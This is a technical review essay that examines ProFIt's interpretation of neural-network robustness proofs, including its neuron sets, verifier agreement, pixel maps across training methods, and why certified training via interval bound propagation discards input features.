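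*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) does give a guarantee of this type, for another kind of proof. The verifier it uses, Marabou, writes out its proofs so that an independent program can check them. Each proof is a tree of cases, and each case ends in a contradiction, for instance that a quantity which must equal 0 is at most −2. The contradiction uses *lemmas*, which are tighter bounds on single variables that the verifier derived along the way. If replacing one lemma with the original, looser bound changes the −2 to −1, the contradiction still holds and the case doesn't need that lemma.

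A tighter bound can only help the contradiction, so no lemma counts against it. Isac and colleagues can therefore drop the lemmas that contribute least until the slack runs out, and they prove that this leaves the fewest possible lemmas for that contradiction. The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole tree, because different cases can share lemmas. ProFIt can't use the same argument, because neurons in a last hidden layer can count for or against the property being proved.

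When Isac and colleagues drop a lemma, the rest is still a valid proof about the same network. ProFIt changes the network when it prunes a neuron, so the remaining features prove a property of the pruned network. In the second example, neuron 1 proves the pruned network robust. In the original network, neuron 4 can still reduce the margin by up to 2, and the proof needs all three other neurons to offset that. The larger set therefore describes the original proof better than neuron 1 alone, even though it isn't the smallest set under the definition.

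ProFIt also shortens only the last step of a proof. On an MNIST network with seven layers of 250 neurons, Isac and colleagues reduced the average proof from about 49,200 lemmas and closed cases to about 8,800, still far too many for anyone to read. A sufficient set of three neurons depends on a similarly long calculation in the layers that ProFIt does not simplify.

### How small the sets are

Banerjee and colleagues ran ProFIt on the first 500 test images for each network, using α-CROWN as the verifier. They compared its ranking of neurons with two others in the same halving search: a random ranking and a ranking by gradient, meaning how steeply the verifier's bound responds to each proof feature. The last three columns give the average number of neurons in the sufficient set.

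| Data and training | ε | Neurons in the layer | Images proved | Random | Gradient | ProFIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.02 | 100 | 459 | 20.31 | 5.25 | 1.96 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.02 | 1,000 | 415 | 93.29 | 13.73 | 6.02 |
| MNIST, COLT | 0.02 | 100 | 480 | 14.45 | 5.43 | 3.46 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | 0.02 | 100 | 482 | 9.51 | 6.73 | 6.16 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.1 | 1,000 | 191 | 162.39 | 35.79 | 3.29 |
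| MNIST, COLT | 0.1 | 100 | 281 | 29.57 | 12.22 | 3.16 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | 0.1 | 100 | 473 | 10.09 | 7.36 | 6.23 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.2/255 | 100 | 277 | 30.36 | 18.28 | 11.12 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.2/255 | 100 | 298 | 31.22 | 16.58 | 9.74 |
| CIFAR-10, COLT | 0.2/255 | 250 | 267 | 30.10 | 18.13 | 9.03 |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP | 0.2/255 | 256 | 265 | 7.96 | 7.49 | 5.30 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 2/255 | 100 | 173 | 39.57 | 24.46 | 6.19 |
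| CIFAR-10, COLT | 2/255 | 250 | 229 | 34.64 | 23.25 | 7.76 |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 256 | 206 | 9.41 | 9.21 | 5.10 |

ProFIt's sets are the smallest in every row. It probably beats the gradient ranking because its priority multiplies a neuron's weight by the size of the neuron's output, which the gradient leaves out. With plain intervals, the gradient is just the weight, so a neuron with weight 1 that never outputs more than 0.01 ranks above one with weight 0.5 that outputs 3.

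The most striking result is for the PGD network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where ProFIt needs 3.29 of the 1,000 neurons on average and the gradient ranking needs 35.79. But the 3.29 doesn't quite fit the paper's other numbers. Of the 191 proofs, 131 had sets of at most five neurons and 149 had sets of at most ten. That leaves 18 sets with six to ten neurons and 42 with at least eleven, so even if every other set had a single neuron, the average would be at least 3.67. The counts 131 and 149 also appear in the January 2023 version, alongside a total of 163 proofs and an average of 5.29, so they may be left over from that version. ProFIt's advantage over the gradient ranking is too large for this discrepancy to change the conclusion.

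For the CROWN-IBP networks, the choice of ranking matters much less. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2/255, even a random order gives sets of about eight neurons out of 256. Most neurons in those networks probably output 0 over the whole ball, so few are left to rank.

Some proofs are also much harder to understand than the average one. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, 104 of the 277 proofs needed more than ten neurons, and a person would have to look at many maps to understand one of those. These numbers also cover only the images for which α-CROWN found a proof. For the PGD network at ε = 0.1, it found none for more than half of the 500 images.

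In a separate test, Banerjee and colleagues fixed the number of neurons in the set at values from 2 to 20. More proofs still held with ProFIt's ranking than with either alternative, and the verifier's bound stayed closer to its original value. This is evidence for the ranking that set size alone can't provide, because a small set could still include a neuron that barely affects the bound.

The tests show that ProFIt's sets are small enough to inspect, but not how much smaller they could be, because they include no comparison with the true minimum. Random order is a weak baseline, and neither alternative accounts for the sign of a neuron's effect.

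### Whether another verifier would pick the same neurons

Different verifiers compute different intervals for the same network and ball, so in principle each could lead to a different set of neurons. Banerjee and colleagues checked this on properties that both verifiers in a pair could prove. DeepZ and α-CROWN gave the same top feature in 97.0% to 100% of cases, depending on the network and the radius. They agreed on the top five in 88.3% to 99.5% of cases and on the top ten in 80.3% to 98.3%. The lowest value in each range comes from the CROWN-IBP network for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

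On two MNIST networks at ε = 0.02, Banerjee and colleagues also included CROWN and the complete verifier α,β-CROWN. Every pair of the four verifiers agreed on the top feature more than 99% of the time. The earlier January 2023 version compared DeepZ with the looser IBP. The two agreed on the top feature in at least 97.9% of cases and on the full set of features in 82% to 97%. That comparison left out the standard networks because IBP can prove almost nothing about them.

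This agreement is reassuring, but it is partly due to how priority is computed and how the verifiers work. A feature's priority is a network weight, which is the same for every verifier, times the size of the larger end of its interval. A looser verifier tends to widen all the intervals, which often doesn't change their order. All of these verifiers also pass bounds through the network in some form. The agreement does rule out that the top feature is an accident of one particular way of bounding a ReLU with lines, but leaves open whether the feature reflects something about the network itself or only about the proofs.

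### Running time and scale

ProFIt is fast when α-CROWN is the verifier. Banerjee and colleagues timed this combination on eleven networks, with 100 properties each. On a CPU, the average time per property ranged from 0.30 seconds to 6.28 seconds, and the slowest network was an MNIST network with 10 million parameters. On a GPU, no network averaged more than 0.50 seconds. The search made an average of 5.4 to 9.9 verifier calls per property, including the full run at the start, compared with a theoretical limit of 9 to 12. Each check could take much longer with branch and bound in place of α-CROWN.

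The method only works on networks that its underlying verifier can handle. In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues listed vision transformers and ImageNet classifiers as beyond its limits. Verification software has improved somewhat since then, although transformers are still difficult to verify. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won the verification competition again in 2026, and the library behind it, auto_LiRPA, supports transformers and networks with residual connections. The timings above used α-CROWN from the same library.

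ProFIt also needs a deterministic verifier. It doesn't work with *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. Smoothing scales to larger networks, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and it produces no intervals for ProFIt to rank.

Because proof features come only from the last hidden layer, two networks can give identical outputs on every input and still have different proof features, as Banerjee and colleagues point out. In the first example, neuron 1 has weight 2 and priority 3. Replacing it with ten identical copies, each with weight 0.2, leaves the margin the same for every image. But each copy has a priority of only 0.3, so neurons 2 and 3, at 0.5 each, move to the top of the ranking, and neuron 2 counts against the correct class.

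## Which pixels the proofs depend on in each kind of network

ProFIt reduces a proof to a handful of neurons. Banerjee and colleagues made a pixel map for each of those neurons to see whether it responds to the digit or to the blank space around it, then compared the maps across the four kinds of training. A network has a map only where it has a proof, so this section reports the number of proofs first.

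### The number of proofs

At the small radii, the standard networks' proof counts fall within the range of the other networks' counts. On MNIST at ε = 0.02, the standard network has 459 proofs out of 500, compared with 415 for PGD, 480 for COLT and 482 for CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2/255, the standard network has 277, compared with 298 for PGD, 267 for COLT and 265 for CROWN-IBP. The CIFAR-10 differences are small for a sample of this size, since a count could easily change by ten or so with a different 500 images.

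Similar proof counts can have different causes. α-CROWN can only prove a property if the network classifies the unmodified image correctly, and robust training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in the study were trained with a radius of 8/255. A CROWN-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained at that radius classified only 48.25% of unmodified test images correctly. The robust network with 265 proofs has them for 53% of the images, so it probably has a proof for nearly every image it classifies correctly. The standard network probably classifies many more images correctly but lacks proofs for a good part of them. Banerjee and colleagues don't report the accuracies that would confirm this.

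The robust networks do differ at the larger radii. When ε on MNIST rises from 0.02 to 0.1, the CROWN-IBP network keeps 98% of its proofs, the COLT network 59% and the PGD network 46%. When ε rises tenfold on CIFAR-10, COLT keeps 86%, CROWN-IBP 78% and PGD 58%. Banerjee and colleagues left out the standard networks at these radii because those networks do not satisfy the properties there, so all four kinds of network can be compared only at the small radii.

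The four-way comparison on CIFAR-10 uses a radius of only 0.2/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so they can't record a change smaller than 1/255, and the original is the only such image in the ball. The MNIST ball is a more realistic test because it allows changes of about five grey levels in each direction.

The number of properties proved also depends on which network represents a training method. In January 2023, Banerjee and colleagues used an MNIST network with standard training and 256 neurons in its last hidden layer, and DeepZ proved 297 of 500 properties at ε = 0.02. In 2024 they used another network with standard training but 100 neurons in that layer, and DeepZ proved 450 (90%). The two versions of the paper chose their images differently, but that can hardly explain a gap of 153. Switching public networks changed the count far more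 than the difference of 23 proofs between standard and certified training in the 2024 counts.

(The 2024 appendix gives slightly different rates for CIFAR-10. One of them, 62.5% for the PGD network at 0.2/255, would be 312.5 images out of 500, so it must come from a different number of images. Nothing below depends on this.)

### From a neuron to a map of pixels

A pixel map gives each pixel a number for how strongly a proof feature responds to it. A proof feature is an interval [L, U], so Banerjee and colleagues work with its midpoint. They give every pixel i its own radius εᵢ, so that the pixel can range from xᵢ − εᵢ to xᵢ + εᵢ, and define the map's value at that pixel as

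½ (∂L/∂εᵢ + ∂U/∂εᵢ).

This is the rate at which the midpoint moves when pixel i gets slightly more room to vary. A program can compute it because verifiers such as α-CROWN obtain L and U through differentiable steps.

For a ReLU neuron that takes its input directly from the pixels, the input at the original image is z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. Over the ball, this input can move by at most r = Σ |wᵢ|εᵢ in either direction, so it covers [z − r, z + r]. The table shows the three possible cases, with the derivative with respect to the pixel value xᵢ in the last column for comparison.

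| Neuron within the ball | Interval after the ReLU | Midpoint's derivative in εᵢ | Midpoint's derivative in xᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always active | [z − r, z + r] | 0 | wᵢ |
| may switch off | [0, z + r] | \|wᵢ\|/2 | wᵢ/2 |
| always off | [0, 0] | 0 | 0 |

If the neuron is always active, widening a pixel's allowed range lowers L and raises U by the same amount, so the midpoint doesn't move and the map is zero at every pixel, whatever the weights. If the neuron may switch off, the ReLU holds L at 0 while U rises, and the map's value at pixel i is |wᵢ|/2. As printed, the formula measures how unevenly the interval widens, which is different from sensitivity.

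For example, a neuron has weight 3 on a stroke pixel with value 1 and weight 1 on a background pixel with value 0, and ε is 0.1. With a bias of −1, its input is 2 and ranges over [1.6, 2.4], so the neuron is always active and its map is blank. With a bias of −2.9, its input is 0.1 and ranges over [−0.3, 0.5], and its map has the value 1.5 at the stroke pixel and 0.5 at the background pixel. The two neurons have the same weights and, at the original image, respond equally strongly to the background pixel.

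In a deeper network, a neuron that is always active can still have a visible map, but only because of earlier neurons that may switch off. With interval bounds and one layer in between, the value at pixel i is the sum of vⱼ|wⱼᵢ|/2 over those earlier neurons j, where vⱼ is the weight from neuron j to the neuron being mapped. A network in which few neurons can switch would therefore have a faint map even if it responded strongly to the background. This complicates comparisons between training methods, which may well differ in how many neurons can switch within the ball.

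This formula may not have produced the published images. Banerjee and colleagues describe the map as the change in the feature's mean value when the input coordinate changes. That description fits the last column of the table better, and εᵢ could be a typo for xᵢ. But Singh and colleagues printed the same formula in 2025, with δ instead of ε. The code for ProFIt is public, so anyone who wants to build on the maps can check which derivative it computes.

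Banerjee and colleagues used a different formula in 2023 and ranked the training methods in the same order as in 2024. In January 2023, they made their maps by drawing 100 random images from the ball, computing the ordinary gradient of the neuron's output at each one, and averaging the gradients. For the workshop version later that year, they drew 500 images. Several of the January networks also differed from the later ones, so the ranking held across changes in both formula and networks, though all the results come from the same researchers.

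The averaged gradient has its own weakness, since it hardly involves the proof. The verifier's intervals determine which neuron gets a map but don't affect the map itself. The random images also cover very little of the ball. If a neuron has equal weights on all 784 pixels, a typical random image shifts its input by about 1/48 of the worst-case shift, because most of the pixel changes cancel. The averaged map must therefore be close to the neuron's ordinary gradient map at the original image. It usefully shows what a neuron that matters to the proof responds to, but it doesn't show the reasoning over the whole ball.

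### What the maps look like

For each kind of network, Banerjee and colleagues show maps of the top proof feature on images from different classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Training | Pixels of the object | Pixels of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | some meaningful regions visible | several pixels also respond |
| PGD | visible | fewer respond than with standard training |
| COLT | visible and easiest to recognise | mostly gone |
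| CROWN-IBP | parts missing | mostly gone |

"Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks" treats standard training and CROWN-IBP as two extremes. The standard network's top feature responds to both the object and its surroundings, while the CROWN-IBP network's top feature omits most of the surroundings but also part of the object. The paper judges that COLT combines the strengths of both. It concludes that, in general, stronger regularisation for robustness makes a proof more selective about which input pixels it depends on.

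The maps look similar at the larger radii for the networks that still have proofs there, and CROWN gives the same pattern as α-CROWN. For some images, the maps show a whole sufficient set of four or five features, not just the top one.

Another set of maps, from the COLT network for MNIST, shows features in descending order of priority. The maps get noisier as priority falls, and the lowest one is completely blank. In the January 2023 version, Banerjee and colleagues add that the low-priority features, which the search prunes, respond to spurious pixels. So the COLT network does contain neurons that react to the background, but they have little effect on the margin. A clean map for the top feature is therefore evidence about the main part of one proof, but it does not describe the whole network.

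The training radius also affects the maps. Banerjee and colleagues compared PGD and COLT networks trained on MNIST with radii of 0.1 and 0.3, and found that the top feature filters out more of the input at 0.3. This is the study's best evidence that training for robustness changes the maps, because only the strength of the training varies and the method stays the same. However, they report only that more input features disappear, without saying whether those features are background, so the result would also fit a network that responded to less of both the digit and the background.

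Architecture may confound the comparison, because the study uses public networks built by different groups. The PGD network for MNIST has five layers, 200,000 parameters and 1,000 neurons in its last hidden layer, while the others have four layers, at most 90,000 parameters and 100 neurons in that layer. Banerjee and colleagues therefore made another set of MNIST maps for standard, COLT and CROWN-IBP networks with identical architecture, but no PGD network, and the differences remained. The PGD comparison looks fairer on CIFAR-10, where they list the standard and PGD networks under the same architecture name, with equal numbers of layers and parameters and 100 neurons each in the last hidden layer.

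#### The SABR exception

SABR, a more recent combined method than COLT, fits the pattern less well. On CIFAR-10, the top feature of a SABR network highlights meaningful parts of the object and leaves out the background, but on MNIST, a SABR network's map doesn't match what a person would look for. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network may be over-regularised, meaning that training pushed it too hard towards high robust accuracy.

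Over-regularisation could be the cause, but the paper doesn't test this, and it wouldn't be hard to test. SABR applies interval bounds to a small box inside the ball, and the size of that box controls how strongly the network has to fit the bounds. If over-regularisation is the cause, the map should improve as the box shrinks.

The exception considerably weakens the general claim about combined training, which was based only on COLT. COLT trains with an unusual layer-by-layer procedure that SABR doesn't share, and the study's two combined methods give different results on MNIST, where background is easiest to identify. It seems safer to attribute the good MNIST maps to COLT and leave open whether mixing attacks with proven bounds generally produces them.

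#### How the claims changed

In the January 2023 abstract, Banerjee and colleagues wrote that the proofs of standard networks "rely on spurious input features", while those of provably robust networks "filter out even the semantically meaningful features". They called combined training the most effective at selective filtering. By the workshop, they claimed only that standard networks rely *more* on irrelevant features than provably robust ones do, and that meaningful features are "sometimes" lost. They were similarly cautious in the 2024 abstract, writing that combined methods "tend to achieve the middle ground".

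In the introduction to the 2024 version, Banerjee and colleagues still write that certified proofs don't rely on any spurious parts of the input, but in the results section they write that the top feature filters out most of them. They also credit PGD with removing "some of" the spurious parts in one place and "the spurious features" in another. Singh and colleagues returned to the absolute claim in 2025. All three researchers behind the central study also co-wrote that 2025 paper, which repeats the findings with maps for the same training methods and reports no new experiments on them, so it adds no independent support.

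Comparing how much networks rely on spurious features is more useful than saying whether each one does. Almost any real network has a nonzero gradient at some background pixel, so nearly all of them rely on spurious features to some degree, but the amount could differ between networks in an interesting way.

### What is missing from the comparison

However, Banerjee and colleagues don't report how much of each map lies on the background. Their evidence consists of maps for selected images, which they call representative, but they don't say how they selected them.

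The share of a map that falls on the background would be easy to compute on MNIST, where the background is the set of blank pixels. One could add up the absolute values of the map over those pixels and divide by the total over all pixels. One could then compare the average share across the 459 proofs of the standard network with the average across the 482 proofs of the CROWN-IBP network. These shares would need a baseline, because most of an MNIST image is blank and even a map of pure noise would score well above one half. On CIFAR-10, someone would first have to outline each object.

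A score would also remove a problem with brightness. In January 2023, Banerjee and colleagues scaled and clipped the gradients for display. If they scaled each map separately, a faint, noisy map looks as bright as a strong one, so readers can compare the patterns within two maps but not how strongly the two features respond.

Phrases such as "human-understandable" are a separate problem because only the researchers judged the maps. They report no study in which participants judged maps without knowing how each network had been trained. People may naturally see more of a digit in a map they expect to be good, and blind ratings would guard against that.

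The main comparison also uses only one network per training method and dataset. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can end up with different last hidden layers, and the study doesn't show how much their maps vary. It's therefore hard to say whether the PGD and COLT maps differ because of the training methods or because of the two particular networks. The contrast between standard and CROWN-IBP training is better supported, because it appears on two datasets, in the check with identical architecture and in the earlier set of networks.

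Finally, the top feature may count against the correct class in some of the maps. In those maps, a bright background would mean that certain changes to the background could hurt the proof, not that the background supports it.

### Sensitivity to a pixel and use of its information

Even perfect measurements of these maps would not settle whether gradients show which parts of an image matter for a network's output. Many papers use gradients for this purpose, as *saliency maps*, and some show that such maps can be badly misleading.

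In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any saliency map should pass. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that looks the same in both networks can't be showing anything the network learned about the classes.

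Some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the ReLUs. It produced practically the same picture however many layers were random. Its output resembled that of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at maps is a poor way to judge them, because a picture of the object's outline seems convincing whether or not the network has learned anything.

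Plain gradients passed both tests, and SmoothGrad passed the one with shuffled labels. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. Banerjee and colleagues did essentially the same in 2023, but they drew the noise uniformly from the ball.

Many methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. On MNIST a blank pixel has the value 0, so the product there is 0 for every network, however it was trained. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method that averages gradients along a path from a reference image, gives the same result if the reference image is black. It multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and the reference, which is 0 for a blank pixel. With either method, the maps for all four networks would have had a blank background. Adebayo and colleagues observed the general effect, in which the structure of the input dominates the map, and found it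 especially prominent on sparse images such as MNIST digits. Banerjee and colleagues cite Integrated Gradients as one of the techniques they adapt, but none of their formulas includes this multiplication, so their maps can show a difference in the background if there is one.

They don't report either test for the 2024 midpoint map, which isn't a plain gradient. The test with random weights would be quick to run and a worthwhile check on a formula that can be zero for a neuron with large weights.

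Passing the two tests can show that a map depends on the weights and labels, but not that the bright pixels are the ones the network uses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the data. On images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed, and both it and the plain gradient highlighted the right object. The paper also notes that nobody knows what the correct map looks like in general. A later survey, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), still presents the two tests as a way to rule methods out.

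#### When the gradient points at the wrong place

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this directly in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which every image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block holds an MNIST digit, which determines the class. The other holds a square with two diagonals, which is the same in every image and carries no information about the class.

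The gradient highlighted both the digit and the square in networks with standard training, but only the digit in networks with adversarial training. Banerjee and colleagues found the same contrast between standard and PGD networks, but here the extra highlighted region, the square, can't be a clue to the class.

Shah and colleagues call the cause *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradient for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that this happens on a simplified version of the dataset, for networks with one extremely wide hidden layer. To see why, suppose a network detects a digit by adding up the evidence from the top and bottom blocks. Its weights for the top block are the same whether or not a particular image has a digit there, so its gradient there is large even when the digit is at the bottom.

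Ordinary MNIST digits stay near the centre, but their strokes vary a lot. The middle of a 0 is blank, while those pixels are usually part of the stroke in a 1, so a network must react to ink there to tell the two apart. Those pixels would still count as background in the map for a 0, as would the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 in the map for a 3. Some of the bright background in the standard maps could be pixels like these, which help the network tell digits apart.

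To see how common the problem is on real data, Shah and colleagues used a measure they call DiffROAR. It works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
2. Keep only the top k percent in each image, black out the rest, train a new network on the result and measure its accuracy.
3. Do the same with the bottom k percent.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

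A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a positive score means that large gradients mark the more informative pixels. Across four image datasets, the gradients of the adversarially trained networks ranked pixels sensibly, while those of standard networks sometimes ranked them very badly. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, however, the gradients of small standard networks marked the informative pixels.

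So the standard network's map is the least trustworthy guide to where the useful information is, and the central study's main claim is based on that map. Some of the difference between the maps may come from how well gradients work on each network rather than from what each network uses, but it is unclear how much. Shah and colleagues took gradients of the class score, whereas Banerjee and colleagues mapped a single neuron of the last hidden layer. The robust networks that Shah and colleagues tested were also all adversarially trained, so their results don't show whether gradients are equally dependable for CROWN-IBP or COLT.

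#### Neither implies the other

The gradient is still correct, since a small change to a pixel where it isn't zero does change the output. Robustness proofs depend on this sensitivity, so a verifier has to allow for changes in the useless block of BlockMNIST too. A map with a bright background is therefore good evidence that the proof has to account for the background, but much weaker evidence that the network gets its answer from there.

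The reverse inference, from a clean background to a network that ignores the background, is just as risky. Take a network that reads a pixel x through the function

g(x) = ReLU(5x − 2) − ReLU(5x − 3).

This function is 0 for every x up to 0.4, rises to 1 at x = 0.6 and stays there. Suppose x is a background pixel with the value 0 and the margin is 1 − 2g(x). Within a radius of 0.1, both ReLUs stay off, the margin is 1, and the property is easy to prove. The derivatives with respect to εᵢ and xᵢ are 0, and so is the gradient at every random image from the ball, so every version of the map shows no dependence on the background. But the network's answer depends only on that background pixel. If the pixel turns white, the margin drops to −1.

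Robust training might well favour functions like this one, since they respond to ink but not to small changes in brightness. MNIST suits them well because most of its pixels are close to black or white. So the network may still use parts of a digit that are missing from a CROWN-IBP map.

The maps can support a claim about sensitivity within the ball. In the networks that Banerjee and colleagues examined, the main proof feature of a robustly trained network seems to respond less to small changes in the background than that of a standard network. Testing whether a network *uses* the background requires changing the background by much more than ε, for instance by replacing it, and checking whether the network's answer changes.

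## Why certified training discards meaningful pixels as well

The CROWN-IBP maps lack most of the background, but also parts of the digit. A single-layer classifier is enough to show why training for robustness can remove both.

### Selection by strength

Suppose that a single-layer classifier separates 8s from 3s, and that a score w·x + b above zero means 8. Its worst-case margin is w·x + b − ε Σ|wᵢ| on an 8 and −(w·x + b) − ε Σ|wᵢ| on a 3. Let the *class signal* sᵢ of pixel i be half the difference between its average value in 8s and its average value in 3s. Over equal numbers of both digits, the average worst-case margin is then

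Σ (wᵢsᵢ − ε|wᵢ|).

Pixel i adds |wᵢ|(|sᵢ| − ε) to this sum if its weight has the right sign, so putting weight on the pixel helps only if its class signal |sᵢ| is greater than ε. An attacker can darken the pixel by ε in every image of an 8 and brighten it by ε in every image of a 3, which closes a gap of up to 2ε between the pixel's averages in the two classes. The same rule holds for cross-entropy loss, except that images with low worst-case margins count more in the averages.

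*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the best robust linear classifier for two classes that differ only in their average image, with Gaussian noise around it. The classifier *soft-thresholds* the class signals, shrinking each one by ε and setting those weaker than ε to zero. If the noise is equally strong on every pixel, the weights are proportional to these thresholded signals. Here are three invented pixels.

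| Pixel | Average in 8s | Average in 3s | Class signal | Weight at ε = 0 | Weight at ε = 0.02 | Weight at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the gap on the left of a 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| At the faint end of a stroke | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |
| In the border | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Without an attacker, every pixel with any class signal gets some weight, including the border pixel. At ε = 0.02, only the border pixel's weight falls to zero. At ε = 0.1, the radius at which Banerjee and colleagues' robust MNIST networks were trained, the faint stroke pixel's weight does too. If all three weights were 1, the average worst-case margin at that radius would be 0.49 − 0.30 = 0.19, whereas the gap pixel alone gives 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. This fits the earlier finding that the top proof feature filters out more of the image when the training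 radius rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

The rule does not depend on what a pixel means. If someone had stamped a white mark in the corner of every 8, the marked pixels would have a class signal of 0.5 and would keep their weight at any radius below that.

The average of 0.20 in the table could come from a stroke that is faint in every image of an 8, or from one that is dark in a quarter of them and absent from the rest. In a deeper network, a ReLU that responds only to pixel values above 0.3 can still detect the dark stroke under attack, but not the faint one. Adding up the faint stroke over many pixels doesn't help, because the attacker's changes add up too.

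### What IBP adds

Adversarial training follows the same rule in a single-layer network, because PGD can find the exact worst case there. The rule may therefore explain why robust networks respond less to the background than standard ones. It does not explain why CROWN-IBP maps are missing more of the digit than PGD maps, because that difference requires a second layer.

Suppose one pixel x can vary by ε in either direction. Two hidden neurons each copy it with weight 1, and the output combines them with weights 1 and −1. The output is x − x = 0 for every input, so its true range has radius 0. IBP treats the two neurons as independent, so it adds their radii and gets 2ε. The IBP loss therefore penalises the network for a sensitivity to x that it doesn't have.

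Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula for linear layers. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and the bars replace every entry by its absolute value, the radii are

true: |W₂W₁| ε  IBP: |W₂| |W₁| ε.

The true radius multiplies the matrices first, so terms with opposite signs can cancel. IBP takes the absolute values first, and then nothing can.

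IBP also overestimates the radius of contrasts that a network needs. Let h₁ = x₁ + x₂ be the ink in two neighbouring pixels, let h₂ = x₂ be the ink in one of them, and let the output be h₁ − h₂, which is just x₁. The true radius is ε, but IBP computes 2ε + ε = 3ε. Under the IBP loss, keeping x₁ helps only if its class signal exceeds 3ε. At ε = 0.1, training would have to discard a pixel with a signal of 0.2, or rebuild the network so that it reads x₁ directly. Rebuilding is easy with two hidden neurons but much harder when hundreds of later neurons use h₁ and h₂ for other purposes.

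The certified networks in the central study come from CROWN-IBP, whose linear bounds on the final margins would let x₂ cancel in this example. But the method shifts from those bounds to plain IBP as the radius grows, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, ending close to plain IBP was essential for certified accuracy at 8/255, the radius used to train the central study's CIFAR-10 networks. At 2/255, keeping more of the linear bounds worked better.

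### Propagation tightness

*Propagation tightness* is the true radius divided by the IBP radius. It is 0 for the two copies of x, 1/3 for the contrast, and 1 wherever IBP is exact. For ReLU networks, Mao, Müller and colleagues compute it for changes to an image so small that no neuron switches on or off and the network is effectively linear. On small MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.05, this approximation was within 0.5% of the exact value up to the training radius, and within 2.2% at twice that radius.

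The tightness depends on the signs of the weights. For a network with two linear layers, IBP is exact only if, for every pixel and score, all the paths between them through the hidden neurons have the same sign. Making all the weights smaller doesn't change the tightness, because both radii shrink by the same factor.

Requiring a tightness of 1 severely restricts a network. For example, ink on the right side of an image is evidence for both 3 and 8, while ink in the left gap is evidence for 8 and against 3, so three of these effects are positive and one is negative. If every hidden neuron connects to both pixels and both scores, no network with these four effects has a tightness of 1. The product of the four paths through any one hidden neuron contains every weight twice, so it is always positive, but the product of the four desired effects is negative. In a densely connected network of this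 type with ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

The network can avoid this problem by giving each pixel separate hidden neurons or by dropping one of the four connections. If it drops the connection from the left gap to the 3, it loses evidence that a person would use. Giving pixels separate neurons requires a wide network. Making a SABR network four times as wide raised its certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 93.38% to 93.85%. For IBP networks on CIFAR-10, added depth stopped helping after seven layers.

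Random weights start far from tight. Two random linear layers joined by 500 neurons have a tightness of about 0.056, so IBP's range is about 18 times too wide. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, a training step that reduces the extra loss from IBP's intervals also raises tightness. They then measured it on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. (The accuracies for COLT come from earlier publications.)

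| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Natural accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Natural accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 0.057 | 51.7% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

At 8/255, IBP's range is about 140 times too wide for the PGD network and about 2% too wide for the IBP network. Natural accuracy falls as tightness rises, and the networks rank in the same order at both radii. But tightness can't explain all the accuracy lost in certified training, because COLT's tightness at 8/255 is only 0.057 and its natural accuracy is still almost 18 points below PGD's.

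### Neurons that switch off

Training can also narrow IBP's intervals by switching neurons off. A neuron that stays off over the whole ball does not widen the intervals in later layers, but it also gives those layers no information about the image.

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues counted *unstable* neurons in MNIST networks. They drew 50 noisy copies of each image from the ball around it and counted a neuron as unstable if it was on for some copies and off for others. Both adversarial and certified training left far fewer unstable neurons than standard training. At ε = 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as the network trained with EDAC, the stronger variant of adversarial training. Sampling can miss unstable neurons, but the counts for the certified networks were very close to an upper limit from IBP, so those low counts are reliable.

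If Banerjee and colleagues used their map formula as printed, having so few unstable neurons would by itself make a map fainter, so the formula could explain why some strokes are missing from the CROWN-IBP maps. The two studies examined different networks, so it's hard to say how many strokes are missing for this reason.

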